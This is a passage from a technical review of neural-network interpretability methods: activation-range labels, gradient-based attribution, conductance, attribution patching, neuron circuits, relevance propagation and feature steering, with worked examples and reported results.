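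Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. A weak activation might represent low confidence that a concept is present, or a related idea instead of a central example. The autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low values. They aren't very worried, because they think the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They also report that rounding very weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. The ResNet-50 results give some reason for caution, since weak activations there had less effect per image but a large effect in total. But those were channels in an image network, and the balance may be different for features that are inactive on most inputs.

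The pattern holds in other models. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested the pattern without using labels. A judge saw four passages that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that did not activate it, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, the researchers themselves, acting as judges, were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest activations. Language models were also less accurate on weak activations than on strong ones, but still did clearly better than chance.

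In a second version, all five passages activated the feature, but four came from one tenth of its range and the fifth from a different tenth. A language model picked out a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51 per cent of the time. It couldn't have told them apart if each feature only marked the presence of one concept, so the meaning of many features shifts with strength. The shift isn't a simple scale from mild to intense, because the model did no better than chance when the four matching passages were weak. Strong activations resemble one another more than weak ones do.

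Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove weak activations. When one of their features was active in the top 70% of its range, the text was Python documentation, but its weaker activations occurred in all sorts of text. They trained versions in which every activation had to be 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse and some features became active extremely often, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the gain in interpretability disappeared. They suspect that these very frequent features carried the information that weak activations normally would.

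### Labels for the whole range

The simplest remedy is to choose examples from all levels of activation. Quirke and colleagues, for instance, gave the model that wrote their labels 40 passages drawn from every tenth of a feature's range. (Others choose examples by their relevance to the output instead of by activation.) The label then has to be able to express more than one concept. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a weighted sum:

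$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j\,P(c_j \mid x),$$

where $P(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_j$ is present in image x. For the first toy unit, a sum of 3 × stripes and 2 × orange would be a far better description than "tiger". For the neuron that responds to snow, the explanation includes 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The method finds the weights by fitting the neuron's activations on a large sample of images, not just the top ones, and keeps at most ten concepts.

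Researchers can test such a label by using it to predict activations on new images. Oikarinen and Weng measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations in the last group of layers of ResNet-50. It averaged 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Linear explanations reached 0.29 with concepts from the dataset's own labels and 0.38 with concepts supplied by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The comparison somewhat favours the linear method, because it is the only one fitted to the whole range of activations. The scoring also relied on a related SigLIP model, but the linear method kept its lead when the researchers used a model from another family.

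A stricter test replaces a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the loss on each image changes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's mean activation scores 0. The best linear explanations averaged 0.07, and the older methods about 0.02 or less. An explanation can therefore predict activations fairly well and still miss most of what matters to the output.

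In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) test labels for language model features by having a model use only the label to rank three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range. A random guess would be right one time in six. To check the method, they used 80 artificial features and compared each correct label with one that swapped the high and middle levels. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. On tests of only whether a feature is active, it scored higher for at most 22, because both labels agree on when the feature is active.

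Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, Zhang and Wang then compared features by their average share of the total activation on an input. Judges ranked the passages correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares, and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, and it did not appear in two of the seven types of autoencoder. Features with larger shares are, if anything, slightly harder to label than others, even though a feature's strongest activations are its easiest to label.

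Scores for individual features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated what proportion of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For a score based on predicting activations token by token, the proportion was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other when only the wording of the labels changed. It fell to about zero in both when they drew a new random set of examples. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten highest-scoring features on one draw had almost no reliable overlap with the ten highest on another. A high score on a single draw is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is right.

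## How much an activation contributes to an output

We can know what a channel responds to without knowing how much it contributes to an output. To measure its contribution, we have to choose an output and connect the activation to it, because a large activation doesn't necessarily make a large contribution.

### Maps that add up activations

Zagoruyko and Komodakis state this shortcut as an assumption and build their maps on it. At each position in a layer's grid, they add up the absolute activations of all C channels:

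$$F_{\text{sum}}(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} |A_k|$$

Other versions raise each absolute value to a power p before adding, or keep only the largest value at each position. The choice can change which position ranks higher. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 3 at one position, and 5 and 0 at another. The position with two moderate activations ranks higher under the plain sum (6 to 5) but lower under the sum of squares (18 to 25).

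The maps look sensible. In the middle layers of a face-recognition network, they were brightest around the eyes, nose and lips, and in the top layers they covered the whole face. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also used the maps for training, by having a small network imitate a larger one's maps while learning to classify images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, this reduced the small network's error from 8.77 to 7.93 per cent. Imitating the larger network's full activations reduced it only to 8.51 per cent.

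So the maps contain information worth copying, but that is weak evidence for the assumption behind them. A map of where the objects are would help a small network even if the brightest positions had little to do with the larger network's decision. The formula also doesn't depend on which output we want to explain. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map whether we want to know why the network gave "cat" a high score or why it gave "dog" one.

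### Weighting channels by their gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, bring the output in through the gradient. They choose a class c, take its score $y^c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, and average the gradient of that score over the Z positions in each channel's grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

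The average is the channel's weight for that class. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one channel has an activation of 6 at the cat's ears, another has an activation of 6 at the dog's snout, and both are zero elsewhere. A sum of absolute values highlights both places equally. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.3, the weighted total is 3 at the ears and −1.8 at the snout. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so its map highlights only the ears. With the weights for "dog", it could easily highlight the snout instead.

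Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because they want to see what supports the chosen class. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object.

Some networks average each channel in the last layer over positions and compute the class scores from these averages with a single set of weights. In these networks, a channel's Grad-CAM weight for a class equals its outgoing weight for that class, up to a constant factor. In other networks, the gradient also accounts for the layers between the channels and the class scores. Averaging the gradient over positions loses information, because a channel that raises the score in one part of the image and lowers it in another can get a weight near zero.

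To test the maps, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with the object's true position. For the classifier VGG-16, the error for the top prediction was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for a method based on the gradient of each pixel. This tests whether a map finds the right object, which is easier to check than whether it divides credit for the output correctly.

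### Gradient times activation

Grad-CAM combines channels to score positions. To score a single unit with activation y, we can multiply the activation by the gradient of the output F with respect to it:

$$y\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

In the toy network, for the picture with stripes and a wheel, this gives 10 × 1 = 10 for unit A, 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 for B and 0.5 × 20 = 10 for C. C has by far the smallest activation, but its product ties with A's for the largest. Each product is exactly what its unit adds to the car score, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations.

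A gets as much credit as C because this product, like the mean, measures activations from zero. If we instead measure from the picture with neither stripes nor a wheel, A gets 0, B still gets 0.4 and C still gets 10. These add up to 10.4, the whole difference between the two pictures' scores.

The product also has a sign, which comes from the outgoing weight because a ReLU unit's activation is never negative. A unit with an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of −0.4 lowers the output by 2, and if its activation doubled, it would lower the output by 4.

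Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a network that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. For each of 100 sentences, they removed the network's 256 filters one at a time and recorded how the score changed. For most sentences, the increases and decreases largely cancelled out, so the final score was a balance between filters pushing in opposite directions. Almost every filter pushed consistently towards either positive or negative sentiment. The activations alone would have shown, at best, how strongly each filter pushed, but not in which direction.

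### Where a single gradient fails

When the output isn't a weighted sum, the gradient may be different at other values of the activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues give two small examples of what can go wrong. (Their preprint has a misprint in each, and the versions here are corrected.)

Gradient times activation can be zero even when the output depends entirely on the activation, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose a unit computes y = 2x from an input x, and the output is z = min(y, 1). When x = 1, y is 2 and z is 1. A small change in y leaves z at 1, so the gradient is zero, and gradient times activation is zero too. Yet setting y to 0 would reduce z to 0.

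The opposite error occurs with z = max(y − 1, 0), which stays at zero until y passes 1. At y = 1.2, the output is 0.2 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.2, six times the output. The product would equal the output if the slope were 1 all the way from y = 0 to y = 1.2, but the slope is 0 until y passes 1.

### Internal influence and conductance

Both errors come from taking the gradient at only one point. We can instead start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input x, and take gradients along the way. The position along this line is α, which runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

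Internal influence averages the gradient over this path:

$$\mathrm{IntInf}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,d\alpha$$

The measure comes from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Datta and others, 2018), which defines it more generally. The researcher chooses an output and a set of inputs to average over, such as all pictures of cats. If the set contains only one picture, the measure is the gradient.

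Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, also takes account of how the unit's activation changes along the path. It adds up contributions from every input variable $x_i$, such as a pixel:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This looks harder than it is. By the chain rule, it equals

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

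so we can move along the path in small steps, multiply the change in the unit's activation at each step by the current gradient, and add up the results. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, pointed out this equivalence and used it to make conductance practical to compute. The original implementation scaled badly.

In the saturated example, y rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 until y reaches 1 and is 0 after that, so the conductance is 1. The table compares the measures on both examples and on a third in which y = −x and z = y. The baseline is x = 0 in all three.

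| Output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(y, 1) at y = 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| max(y − 1, 0) at y = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| y at y = −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Internal influence has the wrong sign in the last row because it doesn't account for the direction in which the activation moved. Conductance matches the change in output in every example because the conductances of a layer's units always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, and each example has just one unit.

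With two units, a measure that satisfies completeness can disagree with the effect of removing a unit. Suppose z = min(y₁ + y₂, 1), and both units rise from 0 to 1. Removing either one leaves z at 1, so neither matters by that test. Gradient times activation also gives both units zero, while conductance gives each 0.5. Both results are valid, because removing one unit tests whether the output depends on it when the other is present, while conductance divides the credit for an output that the two produced together.

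Measuring along a path can also credit a unit that is inactive on the real image. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall again as the input changes steadily. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 5 while the gradient is 2, then falls back to 0 while the gradient is 1. The unit's conductance is 10 − 5 = 5, all of it from the dimmed images along the path, even though its activation is zero for both the black image and the real one.

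### Tests against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the four measures on an Inception image classifier. For each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the score for the top label fell. They repeated this with the other measures and ran a similar comparison with the sentiment network on 100 sentences. These are the average correlations between each measure and the fall in the score.

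| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation size barely predicted the effect of removing a filter from the image classifier. This result comes from a single old network and from filters that already ranked near the top for each photograph, so we can't tell from it how well activation size would predict the effect across all 5,484 filters.

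Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn against concluding from the table that gradient times activation is the better method. Switching off one filter sets one activation to zero and leaves the rest of its layer unchanged. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at its current value is the natural way to approximate the effect of that change. Conductance changes every unit at once, so this test disadvantages it. They attribute internal influence's negative correlation to the terms missing from its formula, one of which is mostly negative in the sentiment network.

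Removing several filters together was a fairer test of conductance. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the image classifier's prediction, and only three photographs required more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five of the 100 photographs.

They then tested whether the measures could pick out filters that matter for a whole class. They chose four groups of five labels, including dog breeds and types of boat, and averaged each filter's score over about 30 training images per label. They used a simple new classifier to tell the five labels apart from only the highest-scoring filters. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, combined over the four groups.

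| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Five filters chosen by conductance did better than twenty chosen by activation. But for the boats alone, with only five filters, gradient times activation did worse than plain activation, 32.9 per cent against 37.8. The new classifier learns its own weights for the chosen filters, so the test measures how well those filters predict the label, and the original network may use them differently.

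### Attribution patching

Work on language models has largely replaced baselines such as a black image with comparisons between two prompts. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of prompts that ask for a city's country, one naming Barcelona and the other Beijing. To find the components that produce "Spain", a researcher can run the Barcelona prompt, replace one activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and see how the output changes. This is called activation patching, a form of ablation in which the replacement value comes from a real input.

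Like other ablations, it needs a forward pass for each activation, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once. If n is the activation on the original prompt, n′ its value on the other prompt and L the measure of output, the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = (n' - n)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

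with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every activation in the model. If n′ is zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation with a minus sign, because it measures the effect of taking the activation away. In the toy network, replacing values from the picture with stripes and a wheel by those from the picture with neither gives 0 for A, −0.4 for B and −10 for C.

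Kramár and colleagues patch components in order of these estimates, largest first, and measure each effect exactly. This shows which of those estimates were too high, but a component whose estimate was far too low ranks near the bottom, so nobody checks it. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

One is saturation, which happens mostly in attention. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token by passing scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. When one share is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely affect it, so the gradient is nearly zero, as it was for min(y, 1). But a patch can change the scores enough to change the share a lot. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network fixes this, and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

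The other cause is cancellation. Suppose patching a neuron changes the output by 10 directly and by −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −9 gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average and moves the neuron up the list.

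On Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, even the uncorrected method found the most influential components with less computation than the alternatives tested, such as patching random groups. The evaluation measured how well the method ranked components but did not check how accurately it estimated the size of their influence.

Later work shows that the sizes can be well off. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function told them almost nothing about it (the correlation was 0.04), and using that curvature as a correction gave errors above 750 per cent. Their alternative adds the second-order term

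$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the final output. If this term is about as large as the original estimate, even the estimate's sign may be wrong. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. Several steps can matter a great deal. At y = 2, the function min(y, 1) has a second derivative of zero as well as a gradient of zero, so a single correction there would change nothing.

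Exact measurements of a few components can also correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors in these estimates have the same sign on a single prompt. They measured a sample of neurons exactly, added the median error to the estimates for the neurons they had not measured, and used the rest of their computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Neurons with large effects don't always have large errors, and measuring only those with the largest estimates leaves the shared error in all the others.

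Sometimes the approximation fails almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. For one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between their results was only 0.089. Attribution patching predicted that changes to words that give a direction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

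### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Despite these errors, gradients can be good enough to find small groups of neurons that carry out a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The output was the difference between the two verbs' logits. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

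For the test they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its mean activation. If m is the average logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that all the neurons have their mean values. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and the researchers count a neuron separately at every token. The circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and roughly a hundred times smaller than those made from the individual entries of the vectors that feed-forward layers add to the residual stream.

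The scores came from a method called RelP, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by a modified gradient. During the backward pass, RelP treats some parts of the network as fixed multipliers: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. The saturated example shows why this helps. At y = 2, min(y, 1) halves its input, so we treat it as multiplication by 0.5. The gradient is then 0.5 and the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches conductance without integrating along a path. At y = 1.2, we treat max(y − 1, 0) as multiplication by 1/6, which gives the correct contribution of 1/6 × 1.2 = 0.2.

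Gated neurons need a further adjustment because they multiply two totals. If the totals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but gradient times value gives 12 for each total, a sum of 24. RelP halves the gradient at these multiplications, so each total contributes 6 and the contributions add up to 12.

In almost all comparisons, RelP found more faithful circuits than integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path, and it used one backward pass instead of ten. Its advantage may be smaller for larger components. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP and a version of attribution patching had the same average error, 0.08, over five tasks.

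Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores for this question and sorted 23 with clear labels into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. On most of their 50 questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron.

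These questions had no second prompt for comparison, so Arora and colleagues measured activations from zero. Twelve neurons then scored highly in every dataset and at many tokens. These neurons were active for every question, and the researchers removed them by hand because their activity gave no information about the task. Gradient times activation similarly gave unit A too high a score in the toy network. When two prompts are compared, a neuron with the same activation on both automatically scores zero.

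## Responding to a stimulus and affecting the output are different properties

Unit B in the toy network is a perfect stripe detector. Its activation is 8 for every picture with stripes and 0 for every other picture. But its outgoing weight is only 0.05, so removing it never changes the car score by more than 0.4.

If B's outgoing weight were 0, B would still detect stripes perfectly, but stripes would have no effect on the car score. If the weight were 20, B's activations would be the same, but stripes would add 160 to the score. A unit's incoming weights and the layers before it determine which inputs activate it, while its outgoing weights and the layers after it determine what its activation changes. These are separate sets of numbers, so even a very strong and specific response doesn't show that the network uses what the unit detects.

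Linear probes have the same limitation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. A probe could detect stripes from B without error because it learns its own weight for B and doesn't use the network's weight of 0.05.

### Does training connect response and effect?

One could object that B is artificial. Its weights were chosen freely, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the same loss, so training seems unlikely to produce a stripe detector if the output hardly depends on stripes.

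The mathematics gives this reply some support. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, and an input x that activates it. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the next layer's totals. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (v\cdot g)\,x.$$

If v is zero, this gradient is zero too, and the loss has no influence on w. The loss can shape what a unit responds to only while the unit affects the output. So if training turned a unit into a stripe detector, the unit's response to stripes probably affected the loss at some stage.

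A unit can respond to a stimulus without affecting the output. Units start with random weights, so they respond to some inputs more than others even before training. In Wang's network of eight neurons, seven kept their incoming weights while their outgoing weights shrank towards zero, so they could still respond to inputs while having less effect on the output. A unit can also keep responding to a feature the network no longer uses. If someone trains a network on animals and then retrains only its last layer to recognise cars, a stripe detector in an earlier layer remains, whether or not the new layer gives it any weight. Even a unit that matters to the loss may not matter to the output being studied, since it could be vital for "zebra" and almost irrelevant for "car".

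How closely response and effect go together in trained networks is therefore a question for experiments.

### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Many of these experiments concern selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one class than to others. Morcos and others (2018) removed whole units and single directions in activation space from image networks. According to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, they found that a unit's selectivity did not predict its contribution to generalisation, the network's performance on new data. In the experiment by Zhou and others (2018) described in the first section, selectivity was only weakly related to the loss of accuracy on a class.

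Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that sorting units by selectivity alone mixes units that matter with units that don't. They tested AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each class, they recorded each unit's selectivity for that class and its average activation over all images. Within each layer, they split the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each of those into four equal groups by average activation, which gave 16 groups.

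They trained a linear probe on each group to identify the class. Separately, they set all the units in the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet, using 2,500 images, and for eight classes in the other networks.

Probes did best on the most selective groups, including those that responded much more to other classes than to the target class. This makes sense because a unit active for everything except junco birds indicates a junco as well as one active only for juncos. But removing the groups that favoured other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the target class.

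In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage, usually far more than removing neighbouring groups. Removing it from AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved the correct label for bookcases down by almost 300 places. The effect varied a lot, and for juncos, removing a group from any layer never moved the correct label down by more than 60 places. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, several other groups also mattered.

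Selectivity and average activation are calculated without using outgoing weights, yet together they helped predict the damage. This is some evidence that training connects response and effect, though the choice of zero ablation may explain part of the result. Suppose one unit averages 10 on the chosen class and 8 on other images, while another averages 2 and 0. The two are equally selective, but on images of the class, zero ablation lowers the first by 10 and the second by only 2. If half the images are of the class, the units' overall averages are 9 and 1, so mean ablation would change each by 1. Hayne and colleagues used only zero ablation and removed whole groups of units, so we can't tell from their results how well the two measures would predict the effect of removing a single unit.

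### Passing relevance back through the network

If a unit can respond strongly but have little effect on the output, the images that activate it most may be a poor guide to what the network uses it for. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses images by the unit's contribution to the output.

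They measure this contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts with the score of one class and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. The share that a unit receives is its relevance. Suppose unit i has activation $a_i$ and a weight of $w_{ij}$ to unit j in the next layer. It contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to j's total, $z_j$, and receives the same proportion of j's relevance:

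$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

In the toy network, relevance equals gradient times activation, so unit B receives only 0.4 despite its activation of 8. In deeper ReLU networks, the basic rule gives similar results, but they can be noisy. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use a version in most convolutional layers that divides relevance only among positive contributions. A unit's relevance depends on the rule as well as on the network.

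Concept Relevance Propagation adds a mask to the backward pass. The researcher chooses one or more channels in a layer, and the method sets the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero before continuing towards the pixels:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for units in the chosen channels and 0 for the rest. The result is a map of where in the picture those channels found their evidence for the class. For one picture of a dog, an ordinary relevance map was brightest around the eye. Separate maps for the "fur" and "eye" channels showed that fur contributed more in total, but its relevance was spread over many more pixels.

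### Examples chosen by relevance

Relevance Maximization uses these scores to choose example images for a channel. For every image in a dataset, the researcher runs the network forward, passes relevance back from a chosen class, and adds up the relevance of all the channel's units. The images with the highest totals become the examples. The class can be the correct one, the predicted one or any other, so the same channel can have different examples for each class. Activation maximization instead ranks images by the sum of the channel's activations, which doesn't depend on a class.

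A unit can respond more strongly to one picture but contribute to the next layer only on another. Suppose units $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed a unit in the next layer that computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and that this unit's relevance equals its activation. On the first picture, $x_1$ is 5 and $x_2$ is 6, so $y$ is 0 and neither input receives any relevance. On the second, $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ is 1, so $y$ is 2 and the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1.

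Achtibat and colleagues found similar differences between activation and relevance in trained networks. One channel in the classifier VGG-16 was most active on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. It was most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile, which suggests that the network used it for grey colours and scaly textures. On the ambulance picture that activated it most, the channel ranked 27th in its layer by relevance and accounted for 0.8 per cent of the total. On the alligator picture where it was most relevant, it ranked second and accounted for 5.1 per cent.

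In another version of VGG-16, a channel was most active on thin white lines such as whiskers and spider webs, but the images where it contributed most to the output mostly contained writing. Some of this writing was faint watermarks on training photographs of safes, whistles, mops and several other objects, and the network had learned to use these marks to predict the labels. Someone who looked only at the images that most activated the channel could easily have missed this.

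Channels with similar responses can have opposite effects. Four channels in the same network responded to buttons. For "laptop", a channel that represented keyboard layouts had positive relevance, and two that represented round buttons had negative relevance. For "remote control", the signs were reversed. The fourth channel contributed little to either label but a lot to "typewriter keyboard".

Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a channel's activation-based and relevance-based sets shared less than 30 per cent of their examples on average. This figure exaggerates the difference in early layers, where thousands of images may contain the same simple feature, such as a red stripe, so two equally good sets may have no images in common.

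Achtibat and colleagues also report two correlations between activation and relevance, both from an intermediate layer of a ResNet. For one strongly activating neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547, so a linear fit to activation would explain about 30 per cent of the variation in its relevance. Across all the neurons in one channel, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was 0.111. They don't name the dataset beside these figures, but the only ResNet they list is a ResNet34 fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species.

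The correlation of 0.547 is weak evidence that training connects response and effect, because the formula for relevance already contains the activation. If the later layers treated every image the same way, the correlation would be perfect. The figure of 0.111 is limited because it compares positions in the image rather than different detectors, since the neurons in a channel share one filter and differ only in position.

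To check that relevance picks out channels the prediction depends on, the researchers switched off the channels in a late layer of VGG-16 one by one. Across 250 images, switching off the 14 most relevant of the 512 channels reduced the output by 85 per cent. When they started with the least relevant channels, the network's confidence stayed high until only about four were left. These results support the ranking of channels on a given image, but they don't test whether the images where a channel is most relevant describe it better than the images that activate it most.

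In a user study, participants judged whether a black border around an image had affected a classifier's prediction. Those who saw the relevance maps and examples were right 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for Grad-CAM, the best of the four other methods. Participants using the other methods saw only maps, so the advantage could have come from seeing any examples at all.

Choosing images by relevance leaves out those that strongly activate a channel without affecting the output, but these images are still evidence of what the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the images chosen by relevance and those chosen by activation. They note that relevance favours images that the network classifies with confidence, because the relevance calculation starts from the class score.

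### Features that describe the input and features that change the output

In language models, researchers can test a feature's effect by steering: raising the feature's activation and seeing how the generated text changes. They often choose which features to steer based on the text that activates them most. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested how well this selection method works for sparse autoencoder features from two Gemma 2 models.

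They first convert each feature's direction into logits with the matrix that the model uses for its own predictions, and list the 20 tokens with the highest values. These are the tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. A feature then gets two scores. The input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

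$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

before and after. Here p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is its rank, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P.

The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer, 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger one. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

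One feature from an early layer was most active on the word "primary", and its list consisted of forms of the same word. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than produce "primary" itself. A later feature had an input score of zero and a list of forms of "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

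A low input score means that the tokens that activate a feature differ from those it promotes. The feature can still respond strongly and to something specific. For example, the feature from the first section that responds to business competition and promotes "war" would probably score low, although its response is quite specific.

Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. Without selection, a generated text of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list.

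AxBench, a steering benchmark, provides a more independent check. It rates whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results published by others, but their own unfiltered features already beat those results. Compared with the unfiltered features, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The higher averages cover only features that passed the filter, so they show that the score identifies features that steer well, but filtering doesn't help with a concept whose feature fails. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07.

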